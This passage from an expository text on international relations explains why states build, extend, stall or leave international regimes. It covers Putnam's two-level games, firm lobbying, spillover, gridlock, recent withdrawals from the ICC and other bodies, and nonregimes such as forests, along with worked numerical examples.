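Moravcsik tested this view on the 1949–50 negotiations that produced the European Convention on Human Rights. He found that new and recently restored democracies were the main supporters of binding enforcement, while established ones such as Britain resisted it. We would expect powerful and long-established democracies to have led if strong states impose their values on others, or if commitment to rights drives governments.

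His explanation is that the government of a fragile democracy wanted a foreign court to make it harder for a future dictator to abolish the rights it had just introduced. A secure democracy faced less of this danger, so it had little to gain from the court in return for losing some control. Mexico's wish to lock in its market reforms through NAFTA may be similar. Here a state wants a regime in order to constrain itself. This motive is easy to miss if one treats the state as a single person with one set of wishes.

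### Deals that must also pass at home

A government that wants an international agreement may be unable to get it approved at home. In a 1988 article, Robert Putnam described this problem as a "two-level game", in which leaders bargain both with foreign governments and with their own legislature, parties and interest groups. He called the set of deals that would win approval at home a country's *win-set*. Two countries can ratify a deal only if it lies in both their win-sets.

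Suppose cleaning up a river costs 100, and countries A and B need to divide the cost. B's legislature will pay at most 55, so A must pay at least 45. The agreements they can reach then depend on how much A's legislature will pay.

| Most that A's legislature will pay | Shares for A that both would ratify | Middle of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 to 60 | 52.5 |
| 50 | 45 to 50 | 47.5 |
| 40 | None | No deal |

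When the limit falls from 60 to 50, A's negotiator can truthfully say that A cannot go above 50, and A saves 5 if the two sides split the difference. A smaller win-set therefore helps in bargaining, until it is so small that no deal is possible. Negotiators have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, which is another case of the asymmetric information that worried Keohane.

The rules for ratification also matter. The United States Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds, so 34 of its 100 members can block a treaty that most senators support. In July 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway, but no president submitted it to the Senate for approval. Putnam used the term "involuntary" defection for cases where leaders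 want to keep an agreement but cannot get it ratified or carried out. Better monitoring does little to prevent this, because the government is not trying to cheat.

International bargaining can also change which policies are possible at home. Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In his account, some officials in each country already favoured the measure that foreigners were requesting, but could not have pushed it through without outside pressure. The West German government was divided over the deal, and the negotiations helped the officials who wanted it to prevail.

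Campaigners can use norms in the same way. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that people who hold a minority view at home often appeal to international norms to strengthen their position.

### Why firms ask for rules and fight them

Firms generally dislike regulation, but they may dislike it more when their foreign competitors are exempt. Suppose a firm earns 20 when no country regulates its product. Complying with a rule would cost it 5, and if only its own country had the rule, it would also lose 7 in sales to foreign competitors. It would earn 8 under a national rule and 15 under an international one.

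If the firm expects no rule at home, it will oppose a treaty, because 20 is better than 15. Let *p* be the chance that its own country will regulate if there is no treaty. The firm then expects 20 − 12*p* without a treaty, so it prefers one when *p* is above 5/12, about 42 per cent. A foreign competitor whose government is unlikely to act will oppose the same treaty. Firms in one industry can therefore take opposite sides, and a firm can change sides when *p* changes, even if its view of the problem stays the same.

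Anti-bribery law followed this pattern, with a national law giving businesses a reason to want an international one. In 1977 the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials, and many of them complained that they were losing contracts to competitors who could still pay bribes. The American government then pressed for a common rule, which the rich countries of the OECD adopted in 1997.

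A firm may also want rules that raise its competitors' costs more than its own, or that protect its property abroad. Patent owners wanted such protection when they supported bringing intellectual property into world trade rules. A firm has more reason to oppose a treaty that would ban a product it depends on if it has no substitute to sell.

### Explanations after the event

One objection to all these accounts is that they can fit any outcome. Almost every international negotiation attracts campaigners, scientists and lobbyists, so a researcher who knows the result can usually credit someone who wanted it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fits several theories. Haas emphasises the role of atmospheric scientists. But DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, backed international limits in 1986, when it faced the prospect of stricter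 American regulation, as the example of the firm would predict.

Timing can help separate such explanations. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making the chemicals. The company's commercial position can hardly have changed much in under three weeks, so the scientists' report probably explains that decision, even if fear of regulation better explains its 1986 decision.

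Timing is informative only if we can observe the supposed cause separately from its effect. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look for a norm in what governments say rather than in whether they comply. When American officials explained at length why they needed mines in Korea, they showed that they recognised a norm against mines even though they did not follow it.

Researchers can also compare cases that differ in the supposed cause but are otherwise similar. Many of the women who campaigned for the vote also campaigned against alcohol, but the campaign against alcohol never reached a tipping point, so energetic campaigners were not enough. Finnemore and Sikkink report Margaret Keck and Sikkink's explanation that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or promise legal equality. Norms against smoking and drinking give this explanation some support, because they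 later grew stronger when people learned about second-hand smoke and harm to unborn children. Richard Price, however, doubts that a norm's content determines whether it succeeds. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that remain legal.

Haas and his colleagues compared each country's policy before and after experts became active, and compared countries with and without active experts. Haas later wrote in *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes* that comparative studies had found a powerful role for epistemic communities and ideas about causes in several areas. However, researchers have mostly studied regimes that exist, where campaigners and experts had some success. We cannot tell from those cases how often equally determined people achieved nothing.

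## How institutions grow and why they stall

A regime can change what its members want after they found it, as the Mediterranean action plan did. Other regimes stop growing or lose members while the problems they address get worse. To explain either outcome, we need a way to tell whether governance has progressed.

| Sign of progress | What researchers can count | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
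| More members | Ratifications and withdrawals | Members may ignore the rules |
| Wider scope | Policy areas in an organisation's mandate | The organisation may lack the staff or money for them |
| More binding rules | Legal obligations and penalties | States may promise only what they would have done anyway |
| Delegated authority | Powers of secretariats and courts, use of majority votes | Formal powers may go unused |
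| Better outcomes | Deaths, pollution, volume of trade | The improvement may have another cause |

These measures can differ widely. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes people for war crimes and other atrocities when national courts will not, has 125 member states and can order them to arrest suspects. But Tajikistan, a member state, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2025, even though the court wants him for alleged war crimes in Ukraine, according to The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026).

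The authority and number of international organisations have also diverged. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2023), in *International authority*, score 76 organisations for each year since 1950 on delegation (the powers members hand to independent bodies) and pooling (how far members give up their vetoes and decide jointly). GIGA's *The Rising Authority of International Organisations* (2017) reports that formal authority has grown significantly in recent decades. But Barnett, Pevehouse and Raustiala (2021), in *The Modes of Global Governance*, observe that the number of organisations has levelled off after rising following the Second World War and again after the Cold War. Heldt and Schmidtke (2017), in *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, point out that an organisation needs money and staff as well as formal authority to carry out the tasks its members give it.

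### Cooperation that spreads

The oldest explanation for why institutions grow is that cooperation in one area creates a need for cooperation in another. The scholar David Mitrany argued during the Second World War that governments would not hand power to a world federation but might let joint agencies run practical matters such as railways and shipping. He expected these agencies to multiply as they proved useful. In 1958 the political scientist Ernst Haas described the process more exactly and called it spillover.

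His case was the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries opened their coal and steel markets to one another in the early 1950s. Removing tariffs was not enough, because railways charged less per kilometre on long journeys but treated a trip across a border as two short ones. Suppose a railway charges 10 for the first 100 kilometres and 6 for each further 100. Moving a load 400 kilometres then costs 28 within one country but 32 if there is a border halfway. Governments that wanted a common market in steel therefore needed to agree on freight rates too, and they did so in 1955. Two years later they signed the Treaty of Rome, which extended the common market to goods in general.

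Haas thought that spillover also worked through politics. Firms, unions and parties began to take their demands to the new institutions, and some former opponents, such as the German Social Democrats, came to support them.

Keohane treated links between issues as a feature of a policy area. Haas's account adds that an institution can create or expose such links itself, so that governance supplied now creates demand for more later. But a government that runs into a problem at the edge of an agreement can either extend the agreement or retreat from it, and the theory does not predict which. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan for a European army. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle began a boycott of Community meetings that lasted about seven months, partly to prevent a move to majority voting. Haas later conceded that he had underestimated leaders like de Gaulle.

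### Officials who help to found organisations

Governments often design new international institutions with help from the staff of existing ones. Johnson, in *The Making of Global Governance*, took a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations from a standard yearbook and recorded whether staff of existing organisations had taken part in creating each one. They had in 65 per cent of cases. Before 1945 states did this work alone, but staff took part in about 40 per cent of cases from 1945 to 1949 and in roughly 55 to 80 per cent in each decade since.

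Johnson's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In 1985 officials at the UN's environment programme wanted a new international body on climate change. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other governments opposed this, preferring to leave the matter to their own agencies. By 1987 the Reagan administration had drafted a proposal for the panel. Johnson argues that such officials can bring about these reversals by organising conferences and drafting plans. A government that would prefer no new body may then offer its own design, for fear of getting someone else's. She compares this to Gruber's argument that some states join a regime because others will go ahead without them, except that here even a strong state can be in that position.

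Officials also try to protect new organisations from government control. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gets part of its money from two other UN bodies, so the United States cannot easily discipline it by withholding funds. In 2002 the Bush administration refused to renominate the panel's American chair and campaigned for an Indian economist, who won and immediately criticised American environmental policy.

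The 65 per cent is less dramatic than it looks, because Johnson counts involvement ranging from supplying information to creating an organisation almost single-handedly, and states took some part in every case. She also expects officials to matter less in questions of security or national survival, and when a small group of capable states knows what it wants. For example, wealthy democracies set up the Financial Action Task Force, a body against money laundering, with essentially no help from international staff. Johnson classes only 13 per cent of the sample as "high politics", but these organisations deal with matters such as defence and energy, where governments have most to lose.

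Her findings suggest that the number of organisations can grow without any increase in demand from states. Experienced officials reduce the cost of setting one up. In the earlier example of a regime that costs 60 to create, halving that cost would make it worthwhile from the sixth agreement instead of the eleventh. Existing designs may save effort too. *Institutional Overlap in Global Governance and the Design of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Reinsberg and Westerwinter, 2023) argues that states use organisations with similar tasks and members as templates for new ones. A new body may therefore resemble an old one because copying was convenient, rather than because the problem required the same design.

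### After Chernobyl

Officials' drafts can go unused for years until a crisis makes governments want them. In 1984 and 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published voluntary guidelines on sharing information and giving help after a nuclear accident. Governments adopted treaties on both subjects within five months of the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine.

| Date in 1986 | Event |
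|---|---|
| 26 April | A reactor explodes at Chernobyl |
| 28 April | A Swedish nuclear plant detects radiation, and Moscow admits that there has been an accident |
| 5 May | Leaders of seven rich democracies, meeting in Tokyo, call for a convention |
| 14 May | Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposes a system of prompt notification |
| 21 July to 15 August | Government experts draft two conventions in Vienna |
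| 26 September | IAEA members adopt both, one on early notification and one on assistance |
| 27 October | The notification convention comes into force |

The accident increased demand by changing what governments believed about the risk. Suppose early warning would save a country 100 units if a foreign reactor failed, and a warning system would cost it 0.5 units a year, of which 0.1 is for running the system and the rest is for setting it up. A government that puts the chance of such a failure at 1 in 1,000 a year expects to save 0.1 units a year and will not build one. If an accident leads it to raise its estimate to 1 in 100, it expects to save 1 unit a year and will want the system, even though its neighbours' reactors are no more dangerous than before. It may lower its estimate to 1 in 400 once the alarm fades. The expected saving of 0.25 units a year would be too small to justify building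 a system but enough to justify running an existing one, so an institution can outlast the rise in demand that created it.

The accident also made the treaties easier to supply. The Soviet Union's silence had damaged its reputation, which gave it a reason to cooperate, and the IAEA's guidelines gave negotiators a starting point. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States had led to no such treaties, probably because it released little radiation and harmed no other country.

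In 1986 governments promised to warn their neighbours of nuclear accidents, which was easier than agreeing on common safety standards that could force a country to rebuild its reactors. A convention on nuclear safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on members to review one another's reports. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed adding a stricter rule on reactor design, but in 2015 the members settled for a declaration that was not legally binding. Crises may drive demand for governance in several areas, as Acharya argues, but governments seem to use them mainly to adopt rules they were already close to accepting.

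### Gridlock

The political scientists Thomas Hale, David Held and Kevin Young accept that cooperation can breed more cooperation, but argue in their 2013 book *Gridlock* that the process has begun to defeat itself. openDemocracy's *Gridlock*, Held's summary of the argument, describes a postwar cycle in which institutions kept the peace between great powers and opened markets, trade and investment then tied countries together, and governments responded to this interdependence with more institutions. The same success enriched new powers and produced more complicated problems. Held concludes that the need for cooperation has never been higher, while its supply has stalled. The book describes four "pathways" to this result:

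- growing multipolarity, because more states now matter to any solution
- institutional inertia, because the powers that dominated in 1945 hold privileges, such as seats on the UN Security Council, that no longer match the distribution of power
- harder problems, because trade talks, for example, have moved on from tariffs to food safety and labour standards, about which countries often disagree sharply
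- fragmentation, because overlapping institutions have conflicting mandates and compete for money.

Multipolarity could make agreement much harder by increasing the number of governments that have to accept a text. If each government has a 90 per cent chance of accepting and decides independently, the chance that all of them accept is 73 per cent with three governments and 12 per cent with twenty. Side-payments can improve these odds, and so can majority voting, but the members have to agree on majority voting first.

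Three of the four pathways mainly concern supply. The fourth, harder problems, also affects demand, because governments may all want an agreement on food safety but want different rules. Keohane anticipated part of this, since he thought dense links between issues could make a regime both more desirable and harder to negotiate. His theory does not explain why members keep outdated voting rules that many of them dislike. To explain that, we need to know who benefits from the rules and can block a change.

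Events since 2013 only partly fit the gridlock argument. Held's example of extreme gridlock was climate change, on which a global deal had so far proved impossible. Nearly 200 countries reached one in Paris in December 2015, after negotiators let each government choose its own emissions target. *Five Questions on America's Withdrawal from International Organizations* (Cottiero, 2026) describes another exception. Russia began promoting a UN treaty on cybercrime in 2017, and the General Assembly adopted one without a vote in December 2024. Russia got the universal forum it wanted, but other states secured human rights safeguards that it had not proposed. Large numbers of governments can still reach agreements if they ask less of one another or if enough of them want the new rules. Hale and Held (2018) later identified exceptions and seven pathways out of gridlock, but warned that gridlock was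 feeding a domestic backlash against globalisation, which further weakened institutions.

### Authority that people resist

Michael Zürn, a German political scientist, puts this backlash at the centre of his 2018 book *A Theory of Global Governance*. He argues that international institutions gained so much authority that they provoked resistance. He dates the decisive growth in their authority to the 1990s, when they became more active in enforcing peace, protecting human rights and pressing countries to open their economies.

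A small secretariat cannot force a large state to obey. Zürn believes that states usually defer to it because they recognise its expertise, while continuing to question particular requests, and he calls this "reflexive authority". Pegram (2019), in a review of *A Theory of Global Governance*, explains that Zürn sees two weaknesses in this authority. No higher body can settle a conflict between, say, trade rules and health rules, so decisions tend to reflect narrow technical criteria. The separation of powers is also weak, which allows powerful states to build their advantages into the system.

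People who object may protest publicly, or governments may use one institution to weaken another. The lending arrangements that developing countries built because they distrusted the IMF resemble the second pattern. Zürn expects governance to deepen if those in charge respond with real reform and to reach deadlock if they offer only gestures. Pegram questions the evidence for deepening because Zürn counts adopting formal human rights provisions as substantial reform, whether or not the organisation carries them out.

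The theory also offers an explanation of nationalism. Zürn (2020) argues in *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority* that central banks, constitutional courts and international organisations have locked in policies that parties and parliaments used to decide. Less educated voters in particular feel excluded, and authoritarian populists appeal to them by setting "the will of the people" against these bodies.

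In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) tested in several ways whether states leave more powerful organisations more often, and found no systematic link. They also found that populism and nationalism had not been consistent causes of withdrawal. These findings count against a simple version of Zürn's theory that authority provokes resistance, but he can reply that dissatisfied states rarely leave and more often set up rival institutions. He also holds that the discontent is usually with the whole system, which a comparison of individual organisations would not detect. That defence is reasonable, though it makes the theory harder to test.

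A theory of legitimacy is still necessary, for the reason Hall gave. A state may want a disease monitored across borders but deny that an international official has any right to criticise its hospitals.

### Looser forms

Resistance to strong organisations may help explain the growth of weaker ones. Roger finds that informal bodies such as the G20 have become more common. Barnett and colleagues describe a wider change, in which states share the work of governance with companies, foundations and campaign groups. Gavi, for example, brings together governments, the World Health Organization, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and vaccine manufacturers to supply vaccines.

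Barnett and colleagues sort these arrangements by how they influence behaviour. In a hierarchy, an authority issues and enforces rules. In a market, separate actors respond to incentives, and in a network they negotiate their own rules and rely on trust. Barnett and colleagues think it is only partly true that hierarchies are giving way to markets and networks, as is usually claimed. The pattern differs between policy areas, and the looser forms often depend on rules that states support, just as ordinary markets depend on enforceable property rights. They call this dependence the "shadow of hierarchy".

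A functional theory can explain some of the shift to looser forms of governance by their speed and flexibility, which Vabulas and Snidal emphasise. But Barnett and colleagues list nine causes, including the rise of China, new technology and domestic populism, and could not rule any out. They also observe that newer arrangements tend to have modest aims, and that many local successes may not add up to a solution. Agreements between cities to cut emissions, for example, would not be enough to limit climate change. Governments may have chosen looser forms because these suited the problem, or because nothing stronger was available.

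### Leaving

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The size of the withdrawal depends on what one counts. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, also by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, counts only organisations with a founding treaty, at least three members and an independent secretariat, which leaves six of the 66. All 66 together received less than 3 per cent of what the United States gave international organisations in 2023, according to a calculation in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026).

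Six is still a lot, given that the United States had previously left 18 such organisations, and never more than two in a year. All countries together made 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no rising trend, even with their data extended to 2026.

Some researchers interpret most withdrawals from international institutions as bargaining. About two-thirds of the states that left wanted to negotiate a change, and half eventually returned. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. A state is more likely to leave when its preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when its power is declining and it expects to bargain from a weaker position later. These findings are consistent with a demand-based theory, since membership loses value for a state as the rules drift away from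 what it wants.

American policy also reflects strategic demand. WBHM's *U.S. to exit 66 international organizations in further retreat from global cooperation* reports that officials want to expand the country's influence in UN standard-setting bodies where it competes with China, such as the International Telecommunication Union. Yet in September 2026 the United States left a European anti-corruption group it had belonged to since 2000. Lee (2026), in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift away*, notes that only Russia and Belarus had left it before.

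Seven of the ICC's 125 members have begun the year-long process of leaving. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger objected to the court's legitimacy, calling it an instrument of "neocolonial repression", though their military governments may also fear prosecution. Chad, Venezuela, Nauru and Tajikistan followed after July 2026, when the United States, which is not a member, began a campaign to "dismantle the court". Tajikistan also had its own dispute with the court, which had criticised it in March for failing to arrest Putin. American pressure may have made membership less beneficial to these four states without changing their opinion of international justice.

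Organisations rarely collapse because a member withdraws. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 organisations and found that losing a founding member can hasten an organisation's end, but losing an economically powerful state seems to help it survive, often because the organisation reforms or the state comes back. The United States has already left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, twice, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Cottiero doubts that returning will be as easy this time. She argues that earlier American exits were mostly tactical, whereas the current ones stem from hostility to international organisations in general. The administration has also cut State Department staff and closed whole offices, so a future president could rejoin quickly but would have fewer experienced people to send.

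## Does the need for an institution lead states to build one?

A state's reasons for leaving an institution are a poor guide to why it was worth founding. The theories disagree about when states will found one. Keohane's theory implies that regimes should appear where they would save governments the most trouble, whereas theorists of power expect many useful regimes never to appear, because no state able to create them wants to.

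Testing these claims requires distinguishing need from demand. States need a regime when common rules would ease a problem they share, whether or not they realise it. For example, the world needed rules to protect the ozone layer before scientists' warnings led any government to demand them.

### The functional fallacy

A functional explanation accounts for something by its effects. This is risky because effects come after causes and many useful things have no purpose. A mountain range may protect a country from invasion, but it did not form for that reason. It is therefore a fallacy to infer that states built a regime because it is useful, unless something connects its usefulness to their decision to build it.

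Biologists can explain why hearts exist by what they do, because animals with better hearts left more descendants. International politics has no equally strong process for eliminating bad regimes. There are few regimes to select from, and some survive even though their members would prefer different rules. Haggard and Simmons warned that unless functional theories specify how useful institutions win out over others, they easily become "teleological", treating a purpose as if it could cause its own fulfilment.

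Keohane's defence was that founders foresee a regime's benefits and act on them. The explanation therefore depends on governments noticing the problem, foreseeing that a regime would help, caring enough about the benefits and agreeing on a design. If they fail at any of these steps, no regime follows, even though the need remains.

Haggard and Simmons thought that this version differed little from an ordinary explanation by interests. That is fair, but an ordinary explanation can at least be tested. They proposed a demanding test, in which researchers have to show that governments acted for benefits that only the regime could provide, for benefits that it could provide most efficiently, or out of concern for their reputation under the rules. Showing that a regime is useful is not enough, because states may have created it for another reason. Suppose three countries form an alliance against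 a fourth, find that it also helps them trade, and keep it for trade after the threat has passed. Someone who studied the alliance at that point would see a useful trade arrangement and wrongly conclude that the countries had formed it to trade.

### What founders can foresee

The political scientist Paul Pierson gives several reasons to expect this kind of mistake. In *The Limits of Design* (Pierson 2011, first published in 2000), he argues that functional accounts are plausible only if conditions were favourable when the founders designed an institution, or if learning or competition improved it later.

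Founders may copy an institutional form because it seems proper, whether or not it suits the task. They may also care mainly about the near future. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, dismissed a proposal for pension reform because he did not want to spend political capital on somebody else's problem in 2010. Pierson also cites the committees of the United States Congress, which Henry Clay and his allies created in the early 19th century for short-term advantage. The committees later became central to how Congress works, which Clay had neither foreseen nor wanted.

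Even far-sighted founders make mistakes, because each new rule interacts with many existing ones. The designers of Canada's federation wanted a strong central government, partly because they had watched the American Civil War. They gave the provinces control over matters that seemed trivial. Some of these became very important once governments took on social policy, and Canada is now less centralised than the United States. *The Path to European Integration* (Pierson 1994) uses this example, among others, to make a similar argument about the European Community. Its member governments started in a strong position but lost some control as unforeseen effects accumulated, new leaders with different aims took office, and leaving became harder.

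Pierson accepts that founders sometimes plan for the long term. English monarchs gave Parliament much of their control over finance so that lenders would trust them to repay. He thinks such long-term commitments work best where results are easy to measure and responsibility is clear, as with budgets and money. On that reasoning, Keohane's defence should be more convincing for a regime that lends money than for one meant to make peace more likely.

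Founders may have had a practical reason to build an institution even if it now does something they never imagined. Pierson accepts that governments are probably pursuing their own interests at any given moment. His argument undermines attempts to infer founders' motives from what an institution does now. Letters, drafts and minutes from before the founding are better evidence of those motives. They can show why states built a particular regime, but not how often states with the same reasons built nothing.

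### The missing comparison

Suppose researchers examine 40 regimes and find that states had a strong need for 36 of them. To judge whether need produces regimes, the researchers also have to look at problems on which states formed no regime. The table gives two invented possibilities for 60 such problems.

| | Strong need, regime | Strong need, no regime | Weak need, regime | Weak need, no regime |
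|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1** | 36 | 54 | 4 | 6 |
| **World 2** | 36 | 4 | 4 | 56 |

In world 1, states formed regimes for 40 per cent of the problems with a strong need (36 of 90) and 40 per cent of those with a weak need (4 of 10), so need made no difference. In world 2, they formed regimes for 90 per cent of the problems with a strong need and about 7 per cent of those with a weak need, so need made a very large difference. A researcher who looks only at the 40 regimes can't tell the two worlds apart, because in both of them 36 regimes address a strong need and 4 address a weak one.

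Most research on regimes has been in this position. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007), in *International Nonregimes*, complained that the field had "no control groups". Their example was expert networks, which researchers have credited with helping to create environmental regimes. Experts were also active on the issue of coral reefs, but no regime followed. Experts may therefore be present in the successful cases only because they are present nearly everywhere.

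### Problems without regimes

A nonregime is a problem area in which one could expect a regime but none has formed. The lack of a treaty on street litter doesn't qualify, because nobody would expect states to have one. Dimitrov and colleagues count a case only if states could all gain from cooperating, at least one other condition favours a regime, such as pressure from campaigners or support from the dominant power, and at least three countries have their own policies on the issue. They treat a regime as a formal agreement between governments, so a non-binding declaration does not end a nonregime.

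They describe six cases, two each from economics, the environment and arms control.

| Problem | What governments had done by 2007 | Main obstacles suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolies and cartels | Set up a discussion network of 84 competition authorities | American and European law have different aims |
| Privacy of personal data | Made a limited arrangement between the United States and the European Union | Neither side would change its own system |
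| Deforestation | Negotiated repeatedly without a binding agreement | Little evidence of harm across borders, American and Brazilian opposition, logging interests |
| Damage to coral reefs | Held no formal treaty negotiations | Little evidence of harm across borders |
| Tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons | Made parallel American and Russian pledges with no inspections | States that wanted a treaty had little to offer or threaten |
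| Small arms | Adopted a non-binding programme against illegal trade | Exporters' profits, and the use of arms transfers in foreign policy |

The two economic cases, competition policy and data privacy, are the most damaging to the idea that need is enough. In 1927, a League of Nations report described how restrictive business practices harmed trade. A charter drafted after the Second World War would have included common rules on competition, but the United States Congress did not approve it. The subject returned in the 1990s and stalled again. Firms that merge across borders still have to satisfy many authorities, and businesses have asked for more uniform rules. On data privacy, American and European officials acknowledged that both sides would gain from an agreement, but whichever side's system became the standard, firms on the other side would have to pay for the change. This is the kind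 of dispute Krasner describes, over where on the frontier to settle, and neither side was strong enough to win it.

Tactical nuclear weapons illustrate a different difficulty. Many states without nuclear weapons wanted binding limits, but only the United States and Russia could supply them. The other states' strongest threat was to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have increased the danger they were worried about.

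The list of nonregimes depends heavily on what counts as a regime. The Council of Europe has had a binding convention on data protection since 1981, and countries outside Europe can join it, so privacy is a nonregime only if a regime must include the United States. The small arms case has also changed since the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. The treaty covers small arms and regulates legal as well as illegal transfers, although the United States has never ratified it and Russia has not signed it. As Dimitrov and colleagues point out, every regime was once a nonregime. Some of their cases may therefore have just needed more time.

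### Forests

The public cares about forests, campaigners have lobbied for decades, and governments agree that forests are disappearing too fast. But when industrialised countries proposed a global forest convention before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, developing countries refused because they saw it as a way to interfere with their sovereignty.

Governments then held four sessions of one forum between 1995 and 1997, which produced about 300 non-binding proposals, and four sessions of another between 1997 and 2000. The United States and Brazil led the opposition to a treaty, and Australia and Japan also opposed it. After the eight sessions, the delegates gave up on a binding agreement and created the United Nations Forum on Forests, explicitly giving it no power to make policy.

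Dimitrov attended the new forum's sessions and saw both opponents and supporters of a treaty weaken it. Opponents wanted a body that could not interfere with them. Supporters, including Canada, France, Norway and Russia, wanted the forum to achieve nothing so that the case for a treaty would be clearer. The United States called the forum a success while proposing to delete passages on money, targets and monitoring. A count of international bodies, used as a measure of demand, would have risen in 2000 even though governments had agreed to do nothing binding.

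Several things could explain why there is no forest treaty. It would place heavier obligations on countries with more forest, logging and farming interests are strong, and the United States was opposed. Any of these could have been enough, so the forest case alone cannot show which mattered. Comparing it with other cases helps a little. In 2001 governments signed the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, long-lasting chemicals such as DDT that few voters could have named. Coral reefs did not get a treaty, even though they are popular, no industry group opposed protecting them, and tourism and drug companies stood to benefit.

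Dimitrov argues that governments act on evidence of harm across borders. Persistent pollutants travel through air and water to countries that never used them. Scientists could also show that acid rain and damage to the ozone layer crossed borders, and states created regimes for both. Scientists had good data on how fast forests were shrinking, but most of the proven damage was local. Even Canadian diplomats who wanted a forest treaty conceded that countries could deal with the problem through their own policies. Global assessments of reefs left out the consequences of their decline.

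If this is right, forests and reefs do not really count against the functional theory, because Keohane would not expect states to build a regime for a problem that each believes it can solve alone. Carbon is a gap in this explanation, since clearing a forest releases carbon dioxide that warms every country, and scientists knew this well before 1992. But governments have since dealt with forest carbon mainly through the climate regime, which includes a scheme to reward developing countries for keeping their forests. That regime may therefore meet part of the need for a forest regime.

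A missing treaty may also be merely late. If each problem had a 5 per cent chance of getting a treaty in any year, 46 per cent would still have none after 15 years (0.95 to the power of 15), which is roughly how long the forest talks had lasted when Dimitrov and colleagues wrote. After 36 years, 16 per cent would still have none. The longer a problem goes without a treaty, the less likely it is that the treaty is merely late, but it takes decades to tell.

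### Four Arctic regimes and one failure

*Polar politics* (Young and Osherenko 1993) was an early attempt to include a failure in the comparison. Its contributors examined a common set of hypotheses about power, interests, knowledge and circumstances across five case studies. Oran Young had earlier asked, in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), why states create regimes for some shared problems and not for others that seem similar. He answered that states bargain under a rule of consensus, often without knowing who will gain most in the long run, and that success depends on how this bargaining goes.

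Four of the cases led to regimes, which covered fur seals, the Svalbard islands, polar bears and the ozone layer. The fifth, Arctic haze, did not. The haze is air pollution that drifts north in winter, largely from industrial areas outside the Arctic, and people in those areas have little reason to pay for cleaner polar air.

The 1911 fur seal agreement is a good example of functional demand. Canadian and Japanese crews shot seals at sea, where they lost many of the carcasses and killed nursing females. The United States and Russia owned the islands where the seals bred, and could select young males to kill there without shrinking the herd. All sides could therefore gain if hunting at sea stopped, provided that Canada and Japan were compensated. The four powers agreed to stop it, and the United States and Russia each promised 15 per cent of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and another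 15 per cent to Japan.

The bargain had been available for years. An international tribunal had tried to regulate the hunt in 1893, but its rules did not bind Japan. Svalbard's case was similar. The islands belonged to no state, and mining companies had nobody to settle their disputes. Conferences between 1910 and 1914 produced plans for joint administration by Norway, Sweden and Russia, but no treaty. In 1920 the peacemakers in Paris agreed on a treaty that gave Norway the islands and gave citizens of all member states equal economic rights there. The political setting had changed much more than the need for order. Russia was absent because of its revolution, and a Norwegian diplomat, Fritz Wedel Jarlsberg, had pressed his country's claim on the victors.

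Young and Osherenko found that none of the successes required a single dominant state, and that no one factor accounted for all of them. Explanations based on interests did better than those based on power, and individuals who brokered deals or devised solutions were important in every success. The study can show fairly well that a factor is unnecessary, since one regime formed without a dominant state shows that such a state is not required. It is much weaker evidence of which factors are sufficient, because it has more hypotheses than cases and only one failure.

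### Business demand and a willing leader

Walter Mattli's 1999 book *The Logic of Regional Integration* separated demand from supply more sharply. He asked why some attempts to integrate national markets succeed and others fail, judging each by how far it achieved its own aims. Demand comes from firms that expect to gain from a larger market and press their governments for common rules. Supply depends on a leading state that the others accept, because they can coordinate around it and it can compensate members that lose. A body that monitors and enforces commitments also helps.

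His clearest comparison is between two trade unions of states in nineteenth-century Germany. The need for each was much the same, since traders in many small states faced the same tangle of tolls. In 1828 Saxony, Hanover and others formed a commercial union, partly to keep Prussia at a distance. It had no leader able to hold it together, and members soon began to defect. The customs union led by Prussia began in 1834 with 18 states. Prussia agreed to share the revenue by population, which made membership attractive to small governments that were short of money.

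Mattli also found schemes in which demand was weak. In 1960 seven countries founded the Latin American Free Trade Association and planned to free most of their trade within 12 years. They later extended the deadline to 1980 and then replaced the association with a looser one. Their economies traded relatively little with one another, so few firms had much reason to push governments to meet the deadline. No member could pay the others to continue.

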